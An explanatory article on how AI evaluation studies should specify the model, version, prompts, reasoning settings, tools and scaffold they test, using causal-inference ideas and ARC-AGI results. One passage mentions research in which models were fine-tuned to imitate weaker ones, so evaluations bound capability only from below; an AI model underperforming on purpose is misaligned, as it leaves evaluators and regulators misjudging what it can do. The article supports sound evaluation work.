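# Treatment specification and model version dependence in AI evaluation studies

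## What an AI evaluation study tests

An AI evaluation study measures how well an AI system performs, or how well people perform with access to one. Each study tests a particular model with particular instructions, tools and settings, over a particular period of weeks. Experimenters call the thing being tested the treatment. Its configuration is everything that determines how the AI behaves during the study, from the choice of model to the wording of the prompts. Readers tend to want to know about something broader, such as "AI" in general, the product their colleagues use, or the model due out next spring. A result for one configuration may or may not hold for any of these.

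*Frontier Lag*, an audit of published AI evaluations (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a clinical team tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. The team gives the model no worked examples. The model has no reasoning mode (in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers), no tools and no web search. In the abstract, the team concludes that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fail at clinical diagnosis. By the weekend, a news article reports that "AI" fails at clinical diagnosis, and a doctor who has read both decides that the technology can't diagnose patients.

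The team reported what it found, and the doctor's conclusion was reasonable given the abstract, but a short qualifier was lost between the study and that conclusion: "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search." Gringras and Salahshoor separate three problems that can be confused in such a case: the model may be old, it may come from the lower tier of its family (as GPT-4o mini did when GPT-4o was already available), and the paper may not state the settings. They do not claim that a stronger model would have passed, which only a rerun could show.

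### Model, system and product

The word "AI" in that headline could refer to at least three different things. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed how regulators, standards bodies and researchers use the terms "AI model" and "AI system", found the usage muddled, and proposed a clearer distinction. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts.

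Sun and colleagues decide whether a part belongs to the model or the surrounding system by asking whether the system needs it to produce answers, whether training changed it, and whether it normally stays fixed after deployment. Weights meet all three conditions. A system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can strongly affect the answers, but it contains no trained parameters, so it belongs to the system. A database that the model searches while answering also belongs to the system. Scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) and safeguards such as output filters are also outside the weights.

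Under this scheme, the user's prompt is part of neither the model nor the system, because it is only data passing through. A study's configuration, however, has to include any prompts the researchers write, because the wording can change the score and is therefore part of what the study tested.

A product is a system offered under a brand name, and the name can stay the same when the underlying model changes. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model it then ran on. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy changed the service but may have left the data embedded in the model. The version of a product that matters most for evaluation is often its default deployment, which is what an ordinary user gets with the provider's settings and no special instructions.

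The same model can be part of very different systems. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released healthcare configurations of several existing models. Each configuration pairs the model with a scaffold built for clinical questions and directs its web search to a dedicated index of medical sources. If a diagnosis study is described only as a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship that month, readers can't tell whether it used the healthcare configuration or the bare model.

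A model can be configured in many ways even before anyone writes a prompt. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, for its flagship model of September 2026, lists five levels of reasoning effort and ten tools, including web search, a code interpreter and computer control. If each tool is either on or off, there are 5 × 2¹⁰, or 5,120, possible combinations.

### Snapshots and aliases

Researchers usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model by name. The name may refer to a snapshot, a build that the provider promises not to change, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different build at any time. OpenAI says it offers snapshots so that "performance and behavior remain consistent".

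An alias does not guarantee that the model stays the same. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model currently in ChatGPT and moved to a new build on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A trial that used chat-latest from the start of July to the end of November would have given its participants four builds under one name. OpenAI's changelog calls chat-latest a "snapshot", but it is not one in the sense used here. Google switches its "latest" aliases for Gemini models at each new release, with two weeks' notice by email, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

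The spelling of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers who use Claude models, explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated build of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for a given name but may update the software around them, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each next word. It warns that these updates can cause small differences in behaviour. Differences under the same name can also be larger. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both models understood images. It kept the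 names the same and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

### Three kinds of study

In the simplest design, researchers test a model alone by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and scoring the outputs, usually by machine. Because no human subjects take part, a high score does not imply that people who use the model will do better work, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

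An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that measures how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, in fields from biosecurity to software engineering. All but one were randomised controlled trials with an AI group and a control group. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The term "uplift" is slightly misleading, because access to AI can also worsen performance or not change it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral "treatment effect" for that reason.

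Safety tests before release differ from other evaluations in timing and purpose more than in method. Some are benchmarks and some are uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed looked at whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Red-teaming finds worst cases but gives little information about what a typical user will see. As an example of a benchmark, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that it had tested the model during training on hard business scenarios, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data, and that unintended outcomes were 89% less frequent than with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. A test run during training may involve an earlier build than the one customers later receive.

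### What a randomised trial estimates

Suppose a doctor has ten difficult cases to diagnose. Y(1) is the number the doctor would get right with the AI, and Y(0) is the number the doctor would get right without it. These are the doctor's potential outcomes, and the effect of the AI on this doctor is Y(1) − Y(0). If Y(1) is 7 and Y(0) is 5, the AI increases the number of correct diagnoses by two.

Nobody can observe both numbers, because the doctor works through the cases only once, with the AI or without it. A randomised trial instead estimates an average across doctors. The researchers randomly assign many doctors to the two conditions, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill, experience and everything else. The mean score in the AI group estimates E[Y(1)], the average score if every doctor in the population had the AI. The mean in the control group estimates E[Y(0)]. The difference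 between the means estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average treatment effect.

All of this depends on "1" referring to a single treatment. Suppose the provider updates the model during the trial, and our doctor would get 8 cases right with the old build and 4 with the new one. Y(1), the number right with the AI, then has two values. If every doctor in the trial is like this one, with a Y(0) of 5, and half of the AI group gets each build, the AI group averages 6 and the researchers report a gain of one case. But the old build raises the number right by three and the new one lowers it by one, so the reported gain doesn't describe the effect of either build. Statisticians can define effects for treatments that come in several versions, but the researchers first have to choose which of those effects to estimate.

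Studies also need to specify the control condition, which determines Y(0), as carefully as the treatment. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit the control group to ordinary internet search or tools without AI, while others give it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee remarked that programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any measured effect is relative to the tools the control group had.

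The notation also fits tests of a model alone, with a test question in place of the doctor. These tests have the advantage that researchers can put the same question to two configurations and see both outcomes. The comparison requires repeated runs because models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. It still means little unless the researchers can say what the two configurations were.

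### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists classify the ways a study can mislead by the kind of validity affected, and an AI system that changes or is poorly described threatens each kind. Construct validity is the match between what the researchers did and the concepts in their conclusion. It suffers when one model with one prompt is taken to represent "AI assistance", or when the model changes mid-study and the treatment becomes ill-defined. Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the measured difference. It suffers when participants get different versions of the AI. External validity is whether the effect holds for other people, settings and AI systems. It suffers when the AI in use is no longer the AI in the study.

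A change to the AI system during a trial does not necessarily undermine internal validity if it reaches all participants equally. Paskov and colleagues note that the trial can still yield a sound causal estimate, but of a different quantity, the effect of access to a changing system over that period. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the researchers set out to learn. Paskov and colleagues use the term "intervention fidelity" for whether participants received the treatment that the study design describes.

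### From the tested configuration to other ones

The doctor in the opening case generalized from GPT-4o mini without tools to the chatbot people use by default, and from the tested release to later ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both inferences among the threats to external validity, as "treatment specification mismatch" and "model version generalizability". In its example of a mismatch, researchers test a carefully configured system, and the result may not transfer to users who take the product off the shelf and prompt it loosely. A mismatch of that kind can make AI look better than what people get, while one like the diagnosis case can make it look worse.

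Either inference can fail while the other holds. A trial of this month's default ChatGPT may describe current use well but predict next year's poorly. A trial of a specially tuned assistant might produce similar results across three successive releases without ever reflecting what ordinary users experience.

The tested AI can differ from the AI of interest for three main reasons. The same model can be used with different prompts and settings. Capability also changes between releases, and usually increases. Finally, developers make alignment updates, which are changes to training or safeguards meant mainly to alter how a model behaves, such as which requests it refuses, rather than what it can do.

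In practice these are hard to separate. The 89% reduction that OpenAI reported may reflect competence as well as alignment work, because keeping confidential files private and not deleting the wrong data take both. Readers cannot tell from the figure alone how much each contributed. Settings also change along with models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not let users turn reasoning off or set the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A team therefore could not repeat the diagnosis study with reasoning off and the switch to GPT-6 Astra as the only change.

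## Choosing which effect to estimate

Before they pick a model or write a prompt, researchers have to decide which quantity their study should estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. "The effect of AI on algebra scores" is too vague to be an estimand, because it covers many AI systems whose effects may differ.

Suppose a team wants to know whether AI helps 14-year-olds learn algebra. It gives half the pupils an AI tutor for a term and tests everyone at the end. Write Y(1, k) for the score a pupil would get with the AI in version k, where a version is one complete configuration, and Y(0) for the score without AI. The team could reasonably aim for any of these:

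1. The effect of one fixed snapshot, E[Y(1, s) − Y(0)]. The team chooses a dated build, adds its own prompts and settings, and keeps the whole configuration s the same all term.
2. The effect of the default product, E[Y(1, d) − Y(0)]. Pupils open the chatbot d as any member of the public would find it.
3. The effect of the best performance that elicitation can reach, which is the largest value of E[Y(1, k) − Y(0)] over all versions k. Elicitation is effort spent on prompts, tools and settings to make a model perform as well as it can.
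4. The effect of a service that changes during the study, E[Y(1, K) − Y(0)]. K is whichever version the provider was running when a pupil logged in, so it can differ from one pupil to the next.

The fixed snapshot is the easiest of these to define exactly. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) defines it for language models that stand in for human participants in experiments. The paper treats each answer as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the model, the prompt template and the sampling settings, and holds all three fixed. Because answers still vary from run to run, the quantity of interest is an average over possible answers. A single draw adds noise and can bias the estimate, so the paper recommends averaging several.

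The effect of a service that changes during a trial depends on when it changes. In the earlier example of doctors whose AI changed mid-trial, half the AI group used each build and the gain was one case. If the same update had come later, so that three quarters of the same doctors used the old build, the AI group would have averaged 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 cases, against 5 without AI, and the gain would have been two.

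### Who needs which effect

A school deciding whether to allow a free chatbot needs the effect of the default product, because that is what pupils will open at home. If the school is buying a tutor and the vendor promises to keep the build and its instructions fixed, it needs the snapshot effect. For a three-year subscription to a tutor that the vendor updates at will, the effect of the changing service is closer to what the school needs, but no trial can include versions that the vendor hasn't built yet.

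A regulator worried about worst-case misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, wants to know the most that a capable person could get out of the model, because someone determined to do harm will look for the prompts and tools that work best. The average effect on ordinary users is of little use for this purpose.

A developer needs different estimands at different times. To decide whether a new build is better than the old one, its engineers compare two fixed snapshots under the same settings. Its safety staff need the upper bound before release. If the company later tells customers how much time its product saves them, it should base that claim on measurements of the default product.

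### Hidden versions of a treatment

In 1980, Donald Rubin pointed out that the notation Y(1) relies on two assumptions. One person's outcome must not depend on which treatment other people get, and the treatment must not have hidden versions that would lead to different outcomes. Rubin called the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) work out what researchers can still estimate when the second assumption fails.

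Their main example is surgery. If a hospital has three surgeons, a patient has three potential outcomes under surgery, Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3). The patient has a single "outcome under surgery" only if all three are equal. VanderWeele calls this condition treatment variation irrelevance. Formally, Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person, every treatment a and every pair of its versions k and k′.

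The consistency assumption links these hypothetical outcomes to the researchers' data. In its usual form, the assumption is that the observed outcome for a person who received treatment a equals Y(a). This has no clear meaning when Y(a) has more than one value, as it did for the doctors whose AI changed mid-trial. For such cases, VanderWeele and Hernan include the version in the assumption, so that the observed outcome for someone who received version k of treatment a equals Y(a, k).

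*On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals rather than an assumption, and that it needs no change when versions differ. The disagreement matters little for study design, because on either view readers can't apply an estimate without knowing which versions produced it.

VanderWeele and Hernan note that versions of a treatment can matter for one outcome but not for another. An update that only makes a model refuse more requests about explosives will probably not change its algebra scores, but it could completely change the result of a misuse study.

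Randomisation doesn't remove the problem. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook, describes two randomised trials of an operation with identical populations and protocols. Both teams randomise correctly and follow the protocol, but it doesn't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, the experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital ignores risk and experience when assigning surgeons, and many high-risk patients die. The same could happen in two school trials whose protocols specify only that pupils "may use the chatbot", if teachers in one of them give the struggling pupils a paid version with a stronger model.

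According to the textbook, researchers should refine the description of a treatment until "no meaningful vagueness remains". A trial of exercise should specify how long and how hard people exercise, but it needn't say whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park. Experts decide which details matter based on what they know at the time, and later research may prove them wrong.

Intuition is a poor guide to which details of a prompt matter to a language model. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) examines a common kind of test in which researchers change one detail of a prompt and see whether the answer changes. The study ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 919 patient cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, which could be taken for bias, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it in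 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a team can't assume that a prompt's exact wording is unimportant.

### Why "access to AI" is a compound treatment

In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), Hernán and VanderWeele study "compound treatments", which people can carry out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". The textbook *Causal Inference* illustrates the difficulty with Zeus, a man who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more, so gaining 20 kilograms has no single effect on him.

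"Access to AI" is a compound treatment in the same sense. Researchers can provide it through different models, system prompts, tools and safeguards. They may add a training session, a list of suggested prompts or a technician who answers questions. Participants then choose how to use it. One pupil asks an AI tutor for hints, while another pastes in the homework and copies the answer.

Two trials of "access to AI" can therefore produce different estimates without either being wrong. As *Causal Inference* explains, the average effect in a new community will differ from the effect in the trial if the community has a different mix of versions, even if everyone follows the trial's protocol. Someone who wants to apply the result elsewhere needs to know the trial's mix of versions as well as its average effect.

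### Three remedies

Yang and colleagues summarise three remedies from the causal inference literature. Researchers can refine the treatment, vary it and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average over its versions.

To refine an AI treatment, a team fixes the snapshot and specifies the prompts, tools and settings until the remaining differences no longer matter. This narrows the result, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as informative about one configuration, not about AI in general. Refinement can also fail because, as VanderWeele and Hernan point out, researchers may not know which version each person received, and few people may have received any one version.

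Varying the treatment means deliberately testing several versions and showing that the effect stays about the same. This is often cheap for a model tested alone, because a computer can run the same questions under 20 prompts. Trials with people cost far more. The sample a team needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it wants to detect, so distinguishing two tutors whose effects differ by 2 points takes 25 times as many pupils per group as detecting a 10-point effect. A finding of "no significant difference" between two versions in a small trial is therefore very weak evidence that the effect is stable.

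The third remedy is to accept the mixture and estimate an average. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that researchers can do this without knowing who got which version, if they randomise who gets the treatment. Let K(1) be the version a person would receive in the treatment group and K(0) the version that person would receive in the control group. Under randomisation, the ordinary difference in means estimates the overall effect, E[Y(1, K(1)) − Y(0, K(0))].

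That average is valid only if people continue to receive each version in the way they do now. VanderWeele and Hernan use "regime" for a treatment in a specified version and "policy" for a treatment together with the rule, possibly unknown, that decides who gets which version. In these terms, the fixed snapshot is a regime, while a changing service is a policy, and the provider controls much of its rule.

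The control condition can also have more than one version. Suppose pupils with an AI tutor do better on average than pupils without one, but a few pupils in the control group had private lessons and did best of all. The AI tutor is better on average than this mix of control conditions, but giving every pupil private lessons might be better than giving every pupil the AI tutor.

Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging to separate a real effect from general sensitivity to wording. They compare the change in output after a targeted edit, such as a gender swap, with the change after a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the words. When they applied this method to MedPerturb, a medical benchmark on which earlier researchers had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found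 clear gender bias on a task in which models infer occupations from short biographies.

### A tailored tutor and a default chatbot

The average effect can depend heavily on what share of pupils uses each tool. In a hypothetical example, a tutor tailored to the school's syllabus raises algebra scores by 10 points, and the default chatbot raises them by 2. If 20% of pupils use the tailored tutor and 80% use the default, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points.

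If a share p of pupils uses the tailored tutor, the average effect is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

| Share using the tailored tutor | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 |
| 80% | 8.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 |

A team that tests only the tailored tutor will report a gain of about 10 points whichever row of the table describes the country's schools. A larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. The team doesn't know what share of pupils use each version or how the default chatbot affects scores. Suppose the default lowered scores by 3 points because pupils used it to avoid the work. If 20% of pupils used the tailored tutor and the rest used the default, the average effect would be 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4. The country's pupils would be slightly worse off on average with AI, but the team would still report a gain of about 10 points.

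The team could instead randomise pupils to "AI as you would normally get it" or no AI. This estimates the 3.6 directly. But if a ministry later buys the tailored tutor for half of all pupils, the 3.6 will be out of date, and the trial gives no reliable way to update it. Comparing pupils who used the tailored tutor with those who used the default chatbot won't help much, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. A trial with three groups (tailored tutor, default chatbot, no AI) estimates the 10 and the 2 separately. Anyone with usage figures can then work out the average for a new mix.

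Even this calculation assumes that the pupils who get the tailored tutor benefit from it as much as the others would. Suppose the 20% who get it gain 14 points, while the other 80% would have gained only 9. The tutor's average effect across all pupils is still 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 = 10. But the average effect of AI as pupils receive it is now 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.4, not 3.6. VanderWeele and Hernan's K(1) allows for this because it stands for the version that each person would receive.

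### Typical use or the upper bound

Researchers disagree about whether to test AI as people typically use it or to find the most it can do. In the tutor example, they could estimate the effect of typical use, 3.6, or look for the version with an effect of 10, or for a better one that nobody has built yet.

VanderWeele and Hernan make perhaps the best argument for estimating the effect of typical use, although they write about cancer treatment. A policymaker comparing surgery with radiation can't send every patient to the most skilled surgeon, who couldn't perform that many operations. The policymaker needs the survival rate across the surgeons patients will actually get. For similar reasons, researchers who run pragmatic trials in medicine may deliberately leave parts of the treatment unspecified, so that the mix of versions resembles ordinary practice.

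The analogy is limited because a good system prompt, unlike a good surgeon, can serve many pupils at once. A school that learns the tailored tutor works better can give it to every pupil, but skill at using the tutor is much harder to copy. The case for testing typical use is therefore strongest where results depend on what users do, and weaker where they depend on settings an institution can change for everyone.

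Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for estimating upper bounds on capability, mainly because these give early warning. Something an AI agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, and institutions need time to prepare. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such a capability because an agent may fail for incidental reasons, such as a CAPTCHA or a website's limit on requests. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour a few long, realistic tasks in which people may clear such obstacles for the agent.

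Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable manual intervention because it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Development cost $25. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple four weeks before they published the result and warned that app stores should prepare for spam submissions by agents. One success was enough to justify that warning, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed for an ordinary user.

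In misuse, an attacker who can keep trying may turn an unlikely success into a likely one. Suppose an agent succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting either the chance of at least one success in k attempts or the success rate per dollar alongside a best-case result.

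Which effect a study estimates can matter more than which model it tests. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that differences in elicitation changed measured capability much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks for AI agents. Testing only one default configuration would have missed much of what those models could do.

Such tests give a lower bound on a model's capability, so "upper bound" is a misleading name for the result. If the best of 30 configurations solves 70% of the tasks, the model can solve at least 70%, and a 31st configuration might do better. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says that tests "bound capability from below only". A model might also perform below its ability, and the paper cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to imitate the capabilities of weaker ones. *A Conceptual Framework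 for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A regulator can take a success as evidence of competence, but a failure is evidence against it only to the extent that the testers tried hard and tried the right things. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a score never measures capability directly, because treating it as evidence requires a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

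A study of typical use should normally guide decisions about benefits to ordinary users, and a search for the upper bound should guide decisions about severe misuse. Readers who confuse the two may draw the wrong conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state in the abstract whether a trial is a proof of concept or a test of efficacy, effectiveness or implementation. In medicine, efficacy means the effect under favourable conditions and effectiveness means the effect in ordinary practice. A trial of a tailored tutor with trained pupils is an efficacy trial, so it is misleading to report it under a headline about "AI in schools", as if it had tested effectiveness.

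Neither kind of test measures how people will perform in the future. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would perform if a developer launched the model and users then became much better at using AI over the next few years. In a safety context, people usually want to know the second. Keeping the snapshot fixed doesn't solve this problem, because users keep learning even if the model stays the same. The best result that professional testers can reach in a few weeks doesn't solve it either, because users may eventually find techniques that the testers missed, or most of them may never learn the ones that the testers found. A team could partly address the problem by randomly assigning some participants to practise with the same snapshot for several weeks before the test. The difference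 between their scores and those of newcomers would estimate how much several weeks of practice adds, though not how much several years would.

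## Specifying the configuration

Once a team has chosen an effect to estimate, it has to specify the AI system that produces it. Researchers usually set the parts in roughly this order: the model, the access route, the system prompt, the user prompts, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings, the tools, the scaffold and the safeguards. If nobody sets a part, the provider or the test software supplies a default, and readers won't know what that default was unless the paper reports it.

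Much of the recent evidence on how these parts change results comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes its test settings. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a visual puzzle and answers with a grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple 2D games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. Effects in medicine or teaching could be much larger or smaller than on these benchmarks.

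### Model and tier

The record should contain the exact model identifier that the researchers' software sent, including any date, and the model's tier within its family. A paper that reports testing "Claude 5.5" could mean any of three Anthropic models, which were added to ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, within about two weeks of each other in September and October 2026. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2 varied widely by tier, with 93.3% for Opus 5.5, 83.9% for Sonnet 5.5 and 61.3% for Haiku 5.5.

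Dates matter too, because a model's name may not show which build was tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September, and a build labelled 1017 scored 78.1% in October. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Access route

Researchers can use a model through the provider's app, an API, or another company that hosts it. An app adds the provider's system prompt and tools, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. An API leaves most of these choices to the researchers.

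Two APIs from the same company can produce different results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends the company's Responses API over its older Chat Completions API, partly because the Responses API makes it easy to keep a model's private reasoning from one request to the next. Two teams could therefore send the same instructions to the same snapshot, yet the model would have access to its earlier reasoning in only one of the studies.

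If a model's weights are public, many companies may offer it. When the developer of such a model has no API of its own, ARC Prize tests it through another public provider. Hosts may use different hardware or compress the weights to save memory, so the record should name the host. If the study used an app, the record should include the subscription plan, whether the app's memory feature was on, and whether the accounts were new. If the record omits the access route, readers may mistake a result from a bare API for a description of the product, or the reverse.

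### System prompt

*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a set of ARC Prize posts about a Claude model's result, describes a problem with ARC Prize's own system prompt for the benchmark. The original prompt led GPT and Gemini models to reply with only an action. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can keep its plans from one turn to the next only by writing them in its visible replies, so models that replied with only an action lost their plans. The prompt probably put some models at a disadvantage, even though every model received the same wording. ARC Prize rewrote it to invite notes alongside the action.

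The record should contain the full text of the system prompt. A summary such as "we told the model to act as an experienced doctor" isn't enough for another team to repeat the study. If there was no system prompt, the record should say "none". If the researchers used an app and couldn't see the provider's prompt, they should record that and the date, because the provider may change the prompt later.

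### User prompts and examples

In the medical test described earlier, paraphrasing one sentence changed about 14% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Such changes may barely affect the average score because they can cancel out. If a new wording changes the answers to 14 of 100 questions, with 7 going from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, the score stays the same. Wording can therefore heavily affect a study of particular answers, such as whether the model spots one dangerous drug interaction, even when it has little effect on a study that reports only the average.

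Prompt format doesn't always matter. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) gave two dated OpenAI snapshots the same psychological theories and asked them to write each theory as a program. Half of the prompts, assigned at random, presented the content as labelled instructions, and the other half presented it as connected prose. Panossian expected the labelled format to make the two models' programs more alike. Only 19 of 108 preregistered checks passed, far fewer than the study required to support this prediction, although one measure of similarity did improve. The study measured agreement between models, so it provides little evidence about whether format affects accuracy.

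Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Panossian cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who showed that rigid rules for extracting answers can inflate this sensitivity. For example, a script that takes the last capital letter in a reply will record "B, although some doctors would consider C" as C. A prompt that produces shorter replies would then appear to make the model more accurate. The record should therefore include the scoring rule with the prompt template. It should also give the number, text and order of any worked examples, since these are part of the model's input.

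Researchers should also report how they chose the prompt. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, and each score has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring prompt will, on average, look about 5.6 points better than it is. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

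### Reasoning effort

Many models let users set how much the model reasons before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the standard setup, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The whole test cost $38,000 at low effort but about $26,000 at maximum effort, so price is an unreliable guide to how much effort a study used.

An unusual choice of reasoning mode can also make an improvement look much bigger than it is. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the experimenters had switched on Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which the original model repeated itself on 93% of the problems until it reached a limit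 of 32,768 tokens (word fragments). Thinking is off by default, and with it off, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% in an independent rerun. The edit largely repaired a fault in thinking mode, and left the model about as good as it already was by default.

Researchers should record the effort level, the provider's default level, the token limit and how many answers reached that limit, but few do. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

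Naming the effort level may not be enough to specify the configuration either. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra include a row for effort "none", although OpenAI does not let customers turn the model's reasoning off. ARC Prize does not explain the row. The testers may have left the setting blank, in which case the provider's default would apply, or they may have had access to an option that customers lack. The model scored 35.2% at "none", twice its score at "low", so readers can't safely assume that "none" is the lowest effort level.

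### Sampling settings and number of runs

A language model chooses each token at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Besides the temperature, researchers can sometimes set a seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers. In work on mathematical reasoning that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of leading models could change with sampling settings, seeds, prompt format and hardware. Setting the temperature to zero, where a model allows it, therefore doesn't guarantee that another team will get the same answers.

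The usual remedy is to run each item several times. Persson and colleagues write the outcome of one run as Y* = θ + ε, where θ is the average outcome over all the answers the model might give and ε is the random error in that run. Averaging K independent runs leaves θ unchanged and divides the variance of the error by K.

This matters most for short tests. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 30 questions, and a model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. Its score from one run has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. Two equally good models, each run once, would differ by 10 points or more about half the time. With 16 runs per model, the standard deviation of each average falls to 2.3 points. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the model does on those 30 questions, but the questions may still not be typical of mathematics problems in general.

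The record should give the temperature and any other sampling settings, or note that users can't change them. It should also give the number of runs and how their results were combined. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will produce at least one correct answer in three tries 87.5% of the time, so readers can't interpret a score of "70% correct" without knowing whether it is an average or a best-of-three score.

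### Tools and search

Tools can change both a model's score and what the test measures. A model with web access might diagnose a difficult case by reasoning about the symptoms or by finding the published case report. ARC Prize keeps web search off for a similar reason, and also because a search could leak its unpublished puzzles. It disables code execution and other tools by default and declares any exceptions in its configuration files.

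In a separate test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code using PRO-LONG, a more elaborate scaffold. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict how the guards would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so comparing their scores with the PRO-LONG results would be unfair to the humans.

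Researchers should report which tools were available and how often the model called each one, because a model may have a tool and never use it. If the model could search the web, they should also give the dates of the runs, since the web changes, and say whether they blocked pages that contain the test questions.

### Scaffold

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its past moves and short notes about them. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

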